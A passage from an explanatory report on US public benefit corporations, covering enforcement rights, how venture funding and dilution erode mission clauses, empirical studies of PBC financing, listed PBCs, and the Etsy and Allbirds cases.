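The deal might still have been good for the students. A lender that defaults on its own debts can't easily make new loans, and nothing in the complaint suggests that the two firms planned to change whom MPower serves.

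PBC status may also have made less difference to the result than it seems. Cook would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the committee members anyway, under MPower's charter and a separate safe harbor for conflicted transactions, protections that are also available to ordinary companies. An ordinary company's stockholders could still have asked a court to examine the nine-day search and the rejected $20 million offer under enhanced scrutiny, at least in a claim against the lenders. The lenders might still have won, but they would have had no PBC safe harbor.

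### Who can sue

The people a Delaware PBC is meant to help can't sue its directors for neglecting them. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. If MPower rejected a student because its new owners preferred richer borrowers, the student would have no claim under the PBC statute. The statute gives state attorneys general no role either, though they had a say in OpenAI's conversion because a charity controlled the company.

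Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. If a company is worth $1 billion, its stockholders therefore need $2 million of stock if it is listed and $20 million if it is private. The section's earlier version, *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. Since 2020 the threshold has applied to every kind of suit over balancing.

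The MPower plaintiffs held nearly 30% of the common stock and easily met the threshold. But a deal like MPower's can dilute smaller holders below it. A stockholder who owned 9% before the conversion would own about 1.8% afterwards, and could no longer sue alone over how the new board balances the mission against profit.

B Lab's model statute, reprinted in Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model*, allows a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. It is broader than section 367 because it covers a company's failure to pursue or create its public benefit as well as breaches of duty by directors. The company can bring one, and so can shareholders who owned 2% of any class of its shares at the time of the conduct they object to. They can still sue over that conduct if their stake is later diluted.

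Some states let more people sue. Massachusetts gives the right to any director, and to any shareholder regardless of how many shares they own. California does the same in section 14623 of its Corporations Code, and also lets a company's articles or bylaws name others who can sue. A California company could therefore give its beneficiaries a right to sue, though its shareholders might later remove it.

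| Law | Who can sue over the company's mission | Rights of a parent company's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in listed shares if less | None stated |
| Model statute | The company; holders of 2% of a class | Holders of 5% of the parent can sue |
| Massachusetts | The company; any shareholder or director | Holders of 5% of the parent can sue |
| California | The company; any shareholder or director; others named in its articles or bylaws | Holders of 5% of the parent can sue |

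Under the other three laws, the company can't be made to pay damages for failing to produce its public benefit. That keeps money in the business, but it also leaves stockholders with little financial reason to sue.

The rights of a parent company's owners matter most after an acquisition. In the Larkwell example, the model statute would let an owner of 5% of the swimming-pool company sue over the neglected rural kits. Few such owners would want to, because the switch to pool kits presumably makes their shares more valuable.

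In the abstract of *Making It Easier for Directors To “Do The Right Thing”* (2014), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Strine welcomes Delaware's statute, but he too warns that it relies on stockholders to enforce duties owed to other people. He argues that socially responsible funds must therefore vote for their long-term values even when they could profit by doing otherwise.

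Alexander and colleagues give an example of how little a charter clause may achieve even if it survives a sale. The founders of Pet Right, a PBC that makes organic pet food, donate about a third of its output to animal shelters. They sell the company for 20% less than they could have got elsewhere, in return for the buyer's promise not to seek to change the charter until ten years after both founders have died. Hungry Dog then takes over the buyer, cuts the donations to 5% of output, and has Pet Right buy Hungry Dog's non-organic food, at 20% above the wholesale price, to give to the shelters.

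The charter never changes, and the founders have only weak claims. Their contract doesn't specify how much food Pet Right must donate. If they owned shares in Hungry Dog, they could try to sue through three layers of companies. But Pet Right's directors could answer that they had balanced the interests, and that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are expected under Delaware law to manage it for its parent.

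The article recommends putting more in the sale contract. The sellers could specify the share of output that the company must donate, reserve the right to enforce that promise, and have the buyer agree that a court may order it to comply. They could also name the shelters as intended beneficiaries of the contract. The shelters could then sue to enforce it, which the PBC statute doesn't allow them to do.

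## What raising money does to the charter

MPower's lenders gained control in one emergency deal, but most startups give up control more slowly, by selling shares to venture capital firms, which invest money pooled from pension funds, universities and rich families. Each sale, called a round, usually creates a new class of shares, so the company has to amend its charter and hold a stockholder vote. Stockholders could remove the public benefit clause in the same vote. Investors who care little for the mission may not need to ask for that, because the other terms of a round can change what the company does without changing the clause.

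### The terms of a venture round

Venture investors typically buy preferred shares, take one or more board seats, and negotiate protective provisions, which are vetoes over a list of company decisions. Aguirre (2025) explains in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* that these rights usually give investors more control than the size of their stake suggests.

Preferred shares normally carry votes, like common shares, and also a liquidation preference, which lets their holders recover their investment from a sale before other stockholders receive anything. Suppose investors have put $20 million into Larkwell, the hypothetical maker of well-water test kits, for 40% of its shares, and the swimming-pool company offers $22 million for the business. With common shares, the investors would get $8.8 million. With the preference, they can take $20 million, leaving $2 million for the founders and employees.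 They may well prefer a certain $20 million to another five years of selling rural kits. The public benefit clause doesn't affect how stockholders divide the price.

Directors chosen by investors have the same balancing duty as other directors, and the same freedom in how they carry it out. If Larkwell's founders give two of five board seats to investors and one to an outsider whom both sides accept, the founders can no longer decide alone that rural households come first. A new majority could turn to suburban homeowners, who pay more, and the safe harbor would probably protect that decision. It could also replace the chief executive.

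Protective provisions commonly let investors veto charter amendments, new shares, large debts and a sale of the company. Investors can't use a veto to delete the public benefit clause, but they can stop the founders from strengthening it later, for instance by adding a supermajority provision, or from selling shares to someone who cares more about the mission. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay on an investment firm's website, advises founders to build in protections early, since later rounds make them harder to add. An investor who believes in the mission could use the same veto to keep the clause in the charter.

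Even investors with few votes have influence. Startups often spend more than they earn for years, so they must keep raising money from the same small circle of investors. A founder who expects to need another $10 million next spring has good reason to listen to the people who might provide it.

### Why venture funds need large sales

Venture investors also expect the company to find a buyer or list its shares. A venture fund must return cash to its own investors when it ends, usually after about ten years, though extensions now stretch many funds to 12 or 14. Fund managers typically charge 2% of the fund each year and keep 20% of any profits, so their largest rewards come from successful sales and listings.

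Aguirre illustrates the pressure with a hypothetical fund that puts $10 million into each of ten startups and gets 20% of each. To earn its investors about 12% a year, the fund must turn its $100 million into roughly $300 million over ten years. If all ten startups sold for a respectable $100 million, the fund would receive only $200 million, or about 7% a year. In a more realistic case, five startups fail, three sell for $150 million each and one sells for $250 million. The tenth must then sell for about $800 million for the fund to reach its target.

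A modest, steady business is therefore of little use to such a fund. Larkwell might earn a dependable $3 million a year from rural test kits and still disappoint its investors, because the market for those kits is too small for the company to sell for a very large sum. The investors would want it to enter bigger markets, and its directors could approve that without amending the charter.

### How founders lose their votes

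Founders also lose the power to defend the clause itself. Suppose a company's founders hold 90% of the shares, and the other 10% are set aside for employees in an option pool. The company sells 20% to investors in its first round, 20% in its second, and 15% in each later round. To sell 20%, it issues enough new shares to make up 20% of the enlarged total, which shrinks every existing stake to 80% of its former size. After three rounds, the founders hold 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 49%.

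| Stage | Founders | Employees | Investors | Can founders alone block a simple majority? | Can founders alone block two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Round 1 (20%) | 72.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Round 2 (20%) | 57.6% | 6.4% | 36.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Round 3 (15%) | 49.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | No | Yes |
| Round 4 (15%) | 41.6% | 4.6% | 53.8% | No | Yes |
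| Round 5 (15%) | 35.4% | 3.9% | 60.7% | No | Yes |
| Round 6 (15%) | 30.1% | 3.3% | 66.6% | No | No |

Under Delaware's default rule of a simple majority, the founders can no longer block removal of the clause on their own after the third round. The investors don't have a majority yet either, so the employees' 5.4% could decide the vote. After the fourth round, the investors have enough votes to remove the clause on their own if they all agree and the board proposes the change.

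If the charter requires a two-thirds vote for removal, the founders can block it alone until the sixth round, three rounds after they lose their majority. At that point, they and the employees together hold 33.4%, just enough to block removal if every employee votes with them.

These figures assume that employees have exercised all their options, turning them into shares. Unexercised options carry no votes, so the founders would still have about 52% of the votes after the third round if no employee had exercised any.

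Many founders lose votes faster than this. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) examined venture deals in which investors acquired an average of about 26% of the company per deal. At that pace, the founders in the example would fall below half after two rounds and below a third after four. A two-thirds rule also helps only if it stays in the charter. New investors can ask the founders to give it up as a condition of the next round, and founders short of cash may agree.

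### Do investors avoid PBCs?

Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found early evidence that investors will fund PBCs, so founders don't have to choose between the form and the money. They checked a state list of Delaware PBCs against investment records for 2013 to 2019 and identified 295 funded companies, including MPower, which together had raised more than $2.5 billion over 707 rounds. The ten largest recipients accounted for more than half of the money. Conventional, profit-seeking firms such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz dominated the largest rounds.

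PBCs raised less per round, however. Their median round was $2 million, against $2.9 million for ordinary companies that the same group of investors backed. The gap was much wider in later-stage rounds, at $5 million against $21 million. Dorff and colleagues found that PBC rounds were still smaller after they controlled for company age, industry and funding stage. They suggest that investors may have been limiting their risk in an untested legal form.

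In a much larger study, Chen and Mezzanotti filled the gap in Delaware's public records by obtaining registration data from the state. They counted 5,588 PBCs by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Among startups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies.

The doubling exaggerates the difference because it counts companies that became PBCs only later, in some cases after venture investors had put money in. When Chen and Mezzanotti exclude those companies and adjust for founding year, the gap narrows to 2.9 percentage points. That would still make PBCs about 50% more likely than other startups to raise venture money. The comparison can't show that the form itself attracts investors, since founders who choose it may differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that the form deters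 them.

Chen and Mezzanotti also found that the average PBC deal was slightly larger than others, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million. Both this and the earlier study's finding could be right, because Chen and Mezzanotti's data run two years further, to 2021, and a few huge rounds can raise an average without moving the median.

Investors may accept the form partly because it requires so little of them. Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the law professor Haskell Murray, who found that only 8% of the benefit corporations in one sample had produced a benefit report. In their view, PBC status is secondary for most venture investors, who will tolerate it if the business looks promising enough.

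### Investors who want a mission

Chen and Mezzanotti think some investors actively want PBCs. They tracked venture firms over time and found that after a firm raised a fund that named social impact among its aims, it became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in at least one PBC in a given year. The result barely changed when they excluded specialist impact investors, which formally seek social benefits as well as profit. They acknowledge, however, that a firm that raises such a fund may have been turning toward social causes anyway.

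They therefore looked for a change that the venture firms hadn't chosen. By the end of 2024, 21 states had restricted the use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in investing public money. Public pension funds supply more than 30% of the money that venture firms raise, so these restrictions should make venture firms less keen on companies with a social purpose. After a state adopted one, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.2% across the sample. Founders seeking private money also became less likely to start their companies as PBCs, with the share falling by 0.9 points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

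The estimate for venture deals is imprecise, and it shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.7 points when Chen and Mezzanotti narrow the sample. The method also assumes that a state's policy mainly affects startups based in that state, though venture funds can invest pension money in companies anywhere in the country. The two declines still support the same conclusion, and a rule for pension funds seems unlikely to make the PBC form worse for business.

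If investors' preferences drive demand for PBCs, that demand can fade between funding rounds. New PBC registrations in Delaware peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 by 2023. A founder who adopted a public benefit clause in 2020, when many investors liked the idea, may now be raising money from investors who see no value in it and will soon have voting rights.

Chen and Mezzanotti identified 372 companies that raised venture capital and also switched to PBC status from another form. Nearly 80% switched in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when investors could often have vetoed the change. This is partly because companies that raised their first round before 2013 could not have become Delaware PBCs before that round. But almost 12% switched in the same quarter as the investment, about twice the rate of any nearby quarter, so some investors probably made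 the conversion part of the deal.

Chen and Mezzanotti give no comparable figure for companies that drop PBC status. They report only that no venture-backed PBC that went public had converted back before or around its listing.

### Inside six startups

Aguirre, a law professor at Duke, studied what happens to a company's social work after it raises money, which none of these numbers measures. Aguirre followed six startups with social goals for more than five years, using about 150 interviews, most of them at one company, as well as internal documents and long periods of direct observation. Aguirre concludes that venture capital "crowds out" social goals because it turns a company's attention to fast growth and a lucrative sale, even when the founders and investors sincerely want to keep those goals.

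Aguirre most closely watched a company given the pseudonym Pantry Mate, which sells software to commercial kitchens. Its founders wanted to reduce food waste and make kitchen work less stressful. They raised more than $14 million from a conventional venture firm and an impact investor. Afterwards they laid off the head of sustainability, let a food-waste project lapse when its state grant ended, and dropped a four-day working week after three months, although staff said it had improved their well-being.

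No investor had asked for any of this. The impact investor was "very unsettled" by the layoff and demanded a plan to make up for it. Employees had put the pressure on themselves, and one said that people who wanted slow growth and low risk shouldn't join a venture-backed startup. About two years after the round, the impact investor said that Pantry Mate no longer suited its portfolio because its social work had weakened so much.

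Another startup planned to sell fresh food in rich neighborhoods and use the proceeds to serve poor ones. After it raised venture money, which eventually exceeded $100 million, the founder dropped the poor neighborhoods and told staff to judge every decision on financial grounds alone. Some of this company's investors, too, had social aims. Impact investors told Aguirre that they saw little tension between growth and social impact, because a company that sells more of a useful product does more good. The fresh-food startup's growth did less for the people it had meant to help because it had dropped their neighborhoods.

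Most impact funds also have the same ten-year life and fees as other venture funds. The managers of one fund that Aguirre studied had a stronger incentive to meet its social targets, because they had to give part of their profits to charity if the fund missed them. But the fund had not set those targets in advance and didn't plan to measure results until near the end of its life.

The study is better at showing how crowding out can happen than how often it does. All six companies took outside money, so the study has no similar group without it for comparison. Pantry Mate made its layoffs when money for startups was scarce, and a company with no venture backing might have cut just as deeply or closed. Only one of the six was a PBC, so the study can't show whether a public benefit clause slows the process. Aguirre accepts that this kind of research is meant to explain a process, and that other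 studies would have to test how widely it applies.

One of Aguirre's own cases also suggests that good terms can help. Buffer, which makes social media software, sold about 6% of its shares for $3.5 million and gave its investors no board seat. Its founder chose slow, profitable growth, partly to protect the staff's well-being, and its lead investor grew unhappy. Buffer then used a clause in the original agreement to buy out nearly all of its venture investors for $3.3 million, about half its cash. Aguirre treats this as a failure of contract because careful terms didn't prevent the conflict. But the investors couldn't force Buffer to change course, and the buyout clause let the founder end the relationship. Few startups have enough cash to buy out their investors this way.

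### Whether the studies conflict

Dorff and colleagues, like Chen and Mezzanotti, mainly study whether PBCs can raise money, while Aguirre studies what companies do after they have raised it. An investor can prefer companies with a mission and still run a fund that needs a large sale within ten years.

Chen and Mezzanotti leave open whether PBCs do more good than other companies. Their one piece of evidence is that PBCs are 0.2 percentage points more likely to file patents for environmental technology, but no more likely to file patents overall. The difference may only reflect the kinds of business that choose the form. The evidence also doesn't compare companies before and after they raise money, so it can't test Aguirre's claim. A useful test would follow PBCs and ordinary companies with similar missions, some with venture backing and some without, and measure what they do for those missions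 over several years.

The studies differ over how much commitment the form provides. Chen and Mezzanotti describe PBC status as a way for founders to show investors that they are committed to the mission, because the company can't leave the form without stockholder approval. This makes sense early on, when the requirement stops a founder from quietly abandoning the mission that attracted the investors. It does much less to hold the investors to the mission, because after enough funding rounds they are the stockholders whose approval is needed.

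### Have investors asked a company to drop the form?

There appears to be no documented case of venture investors requiring a PBC to give up its status as a condition of funding. Such requests may still happen without being reported, because the terms of private rounds are usually confidential and a founder who agreed would have little reason to announce it. Investors may also see no need to ask if they expect enough votes to remove the public benefit clause later.

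The best-known dispute over a mission-driven company's structure led the company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Before OpenAI made that change in October 2025, it wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", as Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reports. Its investors evidently considered a PBC conventional enough.

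## What happens when a benefit corporation goes public

Founders can turn away a venture investor who dislikes the mission, but once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, anyone can buy them. As Dammann explains in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), when spending on the mission lowers the share price, a hostile buyer can acquire control, vote to end the company's status as a public benefit corporation, stop the spending and resell the shares at a gain.

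Suppose Larkwell, the hypothetical maker of well-water test kits, has listed its 10 million shares. It could earn $10 million a year but gives up $4 million of that in discounts for poor rural households. If investors pay 15 times annual profit, the company is worth $90 million, or $9 a share. Without the discounts it would be worth $150 million, or $15 a share. A buyer could purchase just over half the shares at $12 each, for about $60 million, then end the discounts and own stock worth about $75 million.

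The plan fails if the founders have enough votes to refuse, or if the discounts pay for themselves. Dammann points out that a good reputation can help a company charge more and hire better people.

A PBC is easier to monitor once it is listed, because it must publish its charter, its proposals to stockholders and the results of their votes. A private PBC can delete its public benefit clause almost unnoticed.

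### The listed companies

Laureate Education, which runs universities, became the first listed PBC in February 2017. Dammann found 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, all Delaware companies. Nine held an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells new shares to the public. Five merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that exists to buy a private business. Two used a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading and the company sells no new ones. The other three were already listed when they became PBCs.

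Ten PBCs joined the market in 2021 but only one in 2023. That doesn't mean investors had turned against the form, because IPOs of all kinds in the United States fell from 1,035 to 154 over the same period. Dammann also counts three PBCs that ended their registration with the securities regulator by the end of 2023, without giving the reasons. (The yearly figures add up to 20 listings, not 19, so they may be off by one.)

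The table covers the best-known cases and several others from a list kept by B Lab. "Unconfirmed" means the company may well still be a PBC, but only its current charter could confirm whether it is.

| Company | Business | When and how it became a listed PBC | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate Education | Universities | February 2017, IPO | Unconfirmed |
| Lemonade | Insurance | July 2020, IPO | Unconfirmed |
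| Vital Farms | Eggs | July 2020, IPO | Unconfirmed |
| Veeva Systems | Cloud software | February 2021, converted while listed | Unconfirmed |
| Amalgamated Financial | Banking | March 2021, new PBC holding company | Unconfirmed |
| Coursera | Online courses | March 2021, IPO | Unconfirmed |
| Warby Parker | Eyeglasses | September 2021, direct listing | Unconfirmed |
| United Therapeutics | Medicines | October 2021, converted while listed | Unconfirmed |
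| Allbirds | Shoes | November 2021, IPO | Stockholders voted to end it in June 2026 |
| Planet Labs | Satellite images | December 2021, SPAC merger | Unconfirmed |
| GreenLight Biosciences | Biotechnology | February 2022, SPAC merger | Taken private in 2023 |

Some of these companies adopted the form only shortly before they listed. Coursera became a PBC in February 2021 and sold shares to the public on March 31. Its new stockholders therefore knew they were buying shares in a PBC, but the public-benefit clause had hardly affected the company before they invested.

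Veeva had traded publicly as an ordinary company for more than seven years when its investors approved its conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2021, six months after Delaware lowered the required vote. They gave up little by agreeing, because Veeva's clause is so broad. Amalgamated wrote commitments modeled on the benefit corporation into its ordinary charter in July 2020, and the following January it approved a new holding company that would be a PBC.

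Investors in most of these companies have had years to press for a vote on the clause, though Anthropic listed only in November 2026. But investors have no reason to object to a mission that costs little, so years without a challenge are weak evidence that the clause could withstand one.

### What listed PBCs put in their charters

Founders who expect a challenge can prepare for it in the charter before they list. Dammann studied how many had done so. Financial data were available for 17 of the 19 PBCs, and Dammann matched each of those 17 with the 20 ordinary Delaware companies that had been listed for the same number of years and had the most similar total assets. Dammann then read all 359 companies' charters, using the version in force when the PBC first traded as a PBC.

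Only four of the 19 PBCs required a supermajority to end PBC status or change the public benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 required a supermajority to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a provision but did not apply it to the public benefit.

Nine of the 19 PBCs had dual-class shares, meaning classes of common stock with different numbers of votes per share. Founders often use them to keep control after selling most of the company. The high-vote shares protect the mission only as long as their holders care about it. Eleven of the 19 had dual-class shares, a supermajority provision on PBC status, or both.

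Dammann also reports that PBCs use dual-class stock somewhat more often than ordinary companies, but the figures behind this comparison are doubtful. They show 94% of PBCs with dual-class stock, which can't be right if only nine of the 19 have it.

The charters contained many other terms that affect how easily stockholders can replace or sue directors. PBCs used these terms about as often as the matched companies did.

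| Charter term | PBCs | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| Directors elected in groups, one group a year | 76% | 77% |
| Supermajority needed to remove a director | 82% | 82% |
| Limits on stockholders acting by written consent | 88% | 87% |
| Supermajority needed for stockholders to change the bylaws | 71% | 67% |
| Directors exempt from some damages | 100% | 100% |
| Stockholder suits restricted to a chosen court | 82% | 69% |

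In a summary of the study, Dammann concludes that most of these terms do not appear to strengthen the commitment. If PBCs had chosen them to protect the mission, the terms should be more common in PBC charters than in others. Some also make the mission harder to enforce. Every matched PBC shielded its directors from some damages, and no PBC made it easier for stockholders to sue over a neglected mission, for instance by promising to pay their legal costs.

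The comparison is good evidence about why companies adopt these terms, but weaker evidence about their effects. If stockholders elect only a third of the board each year, a hostile buyer normally needs two annual meetings to replace a majority. If stockholders can't act by written consent, the buyer must also wait for a meeting to delete the clause. These delays would help a PBC's directors defend its mission even if the company had copied the terms from a standard form, but they would equally help directors who had lost interest in the mission.

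Dammann also found that the PBCs' directors resembled those of other companies and that the PBCs scored no better on a commercial rating of environmental and social performance, though only nine of them had ratings. Twelve of the 17 PBCs still trading at the end of 2023 had B Corp certification, three of them through a subsidiary. Certification can reassure customers, but a company can give it up.

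Many scholars want stricter laws for PBCs. Dammann thinks this is premature because companies and their lawyers are still learning. Each earlier PBC listing a company's law firm had worked on was associated with an increase of about nine percentage points in the likelihood that the company had dual-class shares or a supermajority provision on PBC status. But the sample has only 19 companies, and Latham & Watkins worked on seven of the listings, so the pattern may reflect that firm's habits or clients.

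Dammann also warns that a strong commitment may leave a company stuck with a cause that no longer attracts customers or investors, and that a small group with enough votes to block a change can demand favors for its consent. Founders with extra votes can use them to enrich themselves or to stay too long. A founder might reasonably accept some of these risks, but 15 of the 19 companies had not even taken the simplest step of requiring a supermajority to delete the clause.

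### Etsy

When Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, went public in April 2015, it was a certified B Corp but legally an ordinary Delaware corporation. To keep its certification, it had to become a public benefit corporation by a 2017 deadline.

Converting Etsy to a benefit corporation would have been difficult, because Delaware then required far more than a majority vote to approve a conversion, and anyone who had bought Etsy shares on the exchange could now vote.

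Investors soon grew unhappy with Etsy's slowing growth and high expenses. In 2017 the company dismissed Chad Dickerson, its chief executive of six years, and closed the team that monitored its social and environmental work. Etsy didn't become a PBC and let its B Corp certification lapse that year.

B Lab's legal requirement was meant to make companies' commitments last. It gave Etsy a deadline to make a firmer legal commitment or give up its certification, and the deadline came just as investors were demanding lower costs. Etsy might have kept its certification longer under a looser rule, but it would probably have made much the same cuts.

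PBC status might not have prevented the cuts either. Etsy's directors could have weighed sellers and staff against the share price, but the stockholders who wanted change would still have elected them.

### Allbirds

Unlike Etsy, the wool sneaker maker Allbirds had a public benefit clause in its charter, which named environmental conservation as the benefit. Its co-founder Joey Zwillinger had argued publicly that a company's legal structure could bind its later leaders.

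But Allbirds lost money throughout its history. According to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*, its revenue fell by 19.7% in 2025 and its net loss was $77.3 million. Allbirds' *Schedule 14A Proxy Statement* (2026), which asked stockholders for their votes, reports that the board began to consider a sale or new financing in September 2025. More than 90 possible buyers and investors heard about the opportunity, and five had submitted written proposals by early March.

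The largest offer was $60 million, but it left Allbirds to pay about $26.5 million of its own bills, so the board valued the offer at $33.5 million. American Exchange Group, a fashion accessories and brand management company, offered $37.5 million and agreed to take on those bills. It later raised its offer to $39 million, and Allbirds accepted.

The directors gave mainly financial reasons for the sale: the company's losses, its shortage of cash, substantial doubt that it could stay in business, and the chance to return money to stockholders. They also compared the bids by price. The published reasons don't include the sale's effect on the environment, although the same document states that a PBC's directors must balance all three interests in any sale. The directors may have discussed the environmental effect and found little difference between the bidders. The MPower ruling, which came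 eight weeks after the stockholders' vote, suggests that the omission alone would not support a lawsuit.

Allbirds at first planned to wind up after the sale. The financial opinion that the board received on March 27 assumed that it would, and management estimated that stockholders would get $1.34 a share. But on April 19 the company agreed to sell an investor up to $50 million in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into stock. It planned to use most of the money to buy computing hardware for AI and lease it out. Its first deal was a three-year lease of servers, worth about $2.75 million, to a subsidiary of QumulusAI.

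The board then proposed deleting the public benefit clause. It said that the hardware business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation", and the sale agreement barred Allbirds from returning to the shoe business. The board also cited the possible effect of PBC status on "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives", without giving an example.

The financing argument is hard to assess. The investor had agreed to the notes while Allbirds was still a PBC, and stockholders could approve the financing without deleting the clause. But the investor could decide whether to buy most of the remaining notes, so the board had reason to remove anything that might deter it. Nothing in the proxy statement's account of the notes suggests that the investor asked for the change.

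Delaware law requires only a majority vote to delete a public benefit clause, but Allbirds needed two-thirds of all votes, whether cast or not. It also had dual-class shares.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 6,220,796 | 1 | 6,220,796 | 19.7% |
| Class B | 2,540,381 | 10 | 25,403,810 | 80.3% |

The amendment therefore needed 21,083,071 votes. On June 3, 2026, it received 26,898,660 votes in favor, 28,038 against and 8,315 abstentions, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). The votes in favor were about 85% of all possible votes and 99.9% of those cast for or against.

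Most of the support came from Class B shares, which carry extra votes. Even if every Class A share had voted yes, the other 20.7 million yes votes must have come from Class B, so at least 81% of Class B shares backed the change. Holders of about 42% of Class B shares could have blocked it alone, while Class A holders could not have blocked it even if they had all voted no.

The published vote totals don't show how Zwillinger or any other individual voted. Dammann wrote in 2024 that experience would show whether supermajority provisions and founders with extra votes protect a mission. Allbirds had a two-thirds rule and a class of shares with ten votes each, but the company no longer had an environmental shoe business for the holders of those shares to protect.

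The stockholders had approved the sale of that business at the same meeting, and the sale needed only a majority vote. Allbirds' charter therefore made it harder to delete the conservation language than to sell the business that language applied to.

Two weeks later the company renamed itself Smartbird and appointed Nadia Carlsten, who had run an AI infrastructure company, as chief executive. Carlsten predicted that "in a few months, people won't even remember the shoes" (Dellinger, 2026, *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*). The company had doubled its planned financing to $100 million, but *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) found that it had no customers or data centers yet, despite the lease announced in the spring.

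### Listing or business failure?

Business failure explains the end of Allbirds' environmental work better than its stock market listing does. The company had lost money since its early years as a private business, so going public didn't cause the losses. After a search that reached more than 90 parties, the best offer was $39 million. A private shoe company with the same losses would probably have had to sell or close too.

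Being listed may have made Allbirds' problems worse. The board cited the high cost of running a public company as one reason for selling. Pressure to grow could also have led Allbirds to expand too fast, as Aguirre found at venture-backed startups. But Allbirds had venture investors before it went public, so it would be hard to blame the listing in particular.

The listing helps explain why stockholders voted on the clause at all. After the sale, Allbirds was still listed on Nasdaq and could use the listing to raise money for an unrelated business. Its shares closed at $6.22 on May 7, several times the $1.34 that management had expected to pay out in a winding-up. A private company in the same position would have had less reason to continue. It would probably have paid its debts, distributed the remaining cash and dissolved, ending the clause without a separate vote.

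By June 2026, keeping the clause would have done little for conservation. Smartbird's directors would have had to consider the environment when the company bought and leased computer chips, which use a lot of electricity, but they could have satisfied that duty with an informed discussion. The shoes now belong to a subsidiary of American Exchange Group, and the clause never covered that subsidiary.

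## What happens when a benefit corporation is acquired

American Exchange Group bought Allbirds' shoe business but not the company itself, so the public benefit clause stayed with Allbirds. A buyer that purchases all of a company's shares gets the clause along with the business. It also becomes the only stockholder, and under Delaware law only stockholders can vote to delete the clause or sue to enforce it.

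### A company with one stockholder

Suppose the swimming-pool company buys all 10 million shares of Larkwell, the hypothetical maker of well-water test kits. Voting thresholds in Larkwell's charter no longer protect the clause, because the owner of every share can meet a two-thirds requirement alone. A separate vote for the founders' class doesn't help either, because the buyer now owns that class too. Only the board can propose an amendment, but the pool company can install directors who will propose it. The pool company can then approve the amendment by written consent, perhaps on the day the sale closes.

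If the pool company keeps the clause, Larkwell's directors still have a legal duty to balance profit against rural drinking water. But B Lab's *FAQs on B Corp Certification for Subsidiaries* says that accountability to shareholders is "not meaningful" in a wholly owned subsidiary. The owner could replace directors whose decisions it disliked, and because it has a duty to its own shareholders, it has little reason to sue to protect the mission.

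*A Corporate Paradigm Shift* (2016), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, suggests that the parent's stockholders could bring a double derivative suit, in which they sue the subsidiary's directors on the parent's behalf. But Delaware's 2% threshold counts shares in the PBC itself, and the parent's stockholders own none directly. No court seems to have decided whether they could meet the threshold.

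Outsiders may also learn less after a sale. Delaware requires a PBC to send its benefit statement only to stockholders, so a wholly owned PBC can send it only to its parent. Gibson Dunn notes that even the parent's stockholders have no right to see it.

The parent also controls the money. If it is an ordinary company, its board decides whether to fund the subsidiary based on what would benefit the parent's stockholders. Say Larkwell wants $2 million to expand its rural kits. The pool company's directors can refuse because pool kits would earn more, or provide the $2 million on condition that Larkwell spends it on pool kits. Larkwell's directors could accept that condition and still say they had weighed the interests of rural households, since nobody else was offering money.

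If a buyer takes only 80% of the shares, the remaining stockholders still receive the benefit statement, and those who together hold at least 2% can sue. But the buyer already has enough votes to delete the public benefit clause. If it reaches 90%, Delaware law allows it to merge with the company and pay off the remaining stockholders without a vote.

### Why many buyers keep the form

The buyer of a mission-driven brand is paying partly for its customers' trust. B Lab made this point when explaining why it certifies subsidiaries, saying that a large corporation can then buy a mission-driven company with less risk of "alienating the very consumers" who trusted it. Gibson Dunn adds that a PBC subsidiary can bring its parent good publicity, raise staff morale and attract recruits who share its goals.

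Keeping the clause also constrains a sole owner very little, because nobody else is likely to enforce it and the owner can delete it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Campbell Soup bought the baby food maker Plum Organics in 2013 and had it reincorporate as a public benefit corporation (PBC) that August, just after Delaware's statute took effect. Neil Grimmer, a co-founder of Plum, wanted to raise the idea at his first meeting with Campbell's executives, according to Tagliente (2015) in *Better Know a Deal*. Plum became the first PBC wholly owned by a listed American company.

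Campbell's stockholders could in theory have objected that the change wasn't in their interest. Gibson Dunn thought a parent's board would probably win such a case by pointing to the benefits for the parent's reputation and recruitment. That defense relies on the subsidiary's mission being good for the parent's business, so if the mission stops helping the business, the same reasoning supports getting rid of it.

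### What merger agreements say about the mission

The law firm Ropes & Gray advised Ginkgo Bioworks on its 2022 purchase of Zymergen, a listed PBC. In 2023 the firm described the terms that buyers and PBCs are likely to argue over. The main ones apply between the signing of a merger agreement and closing.

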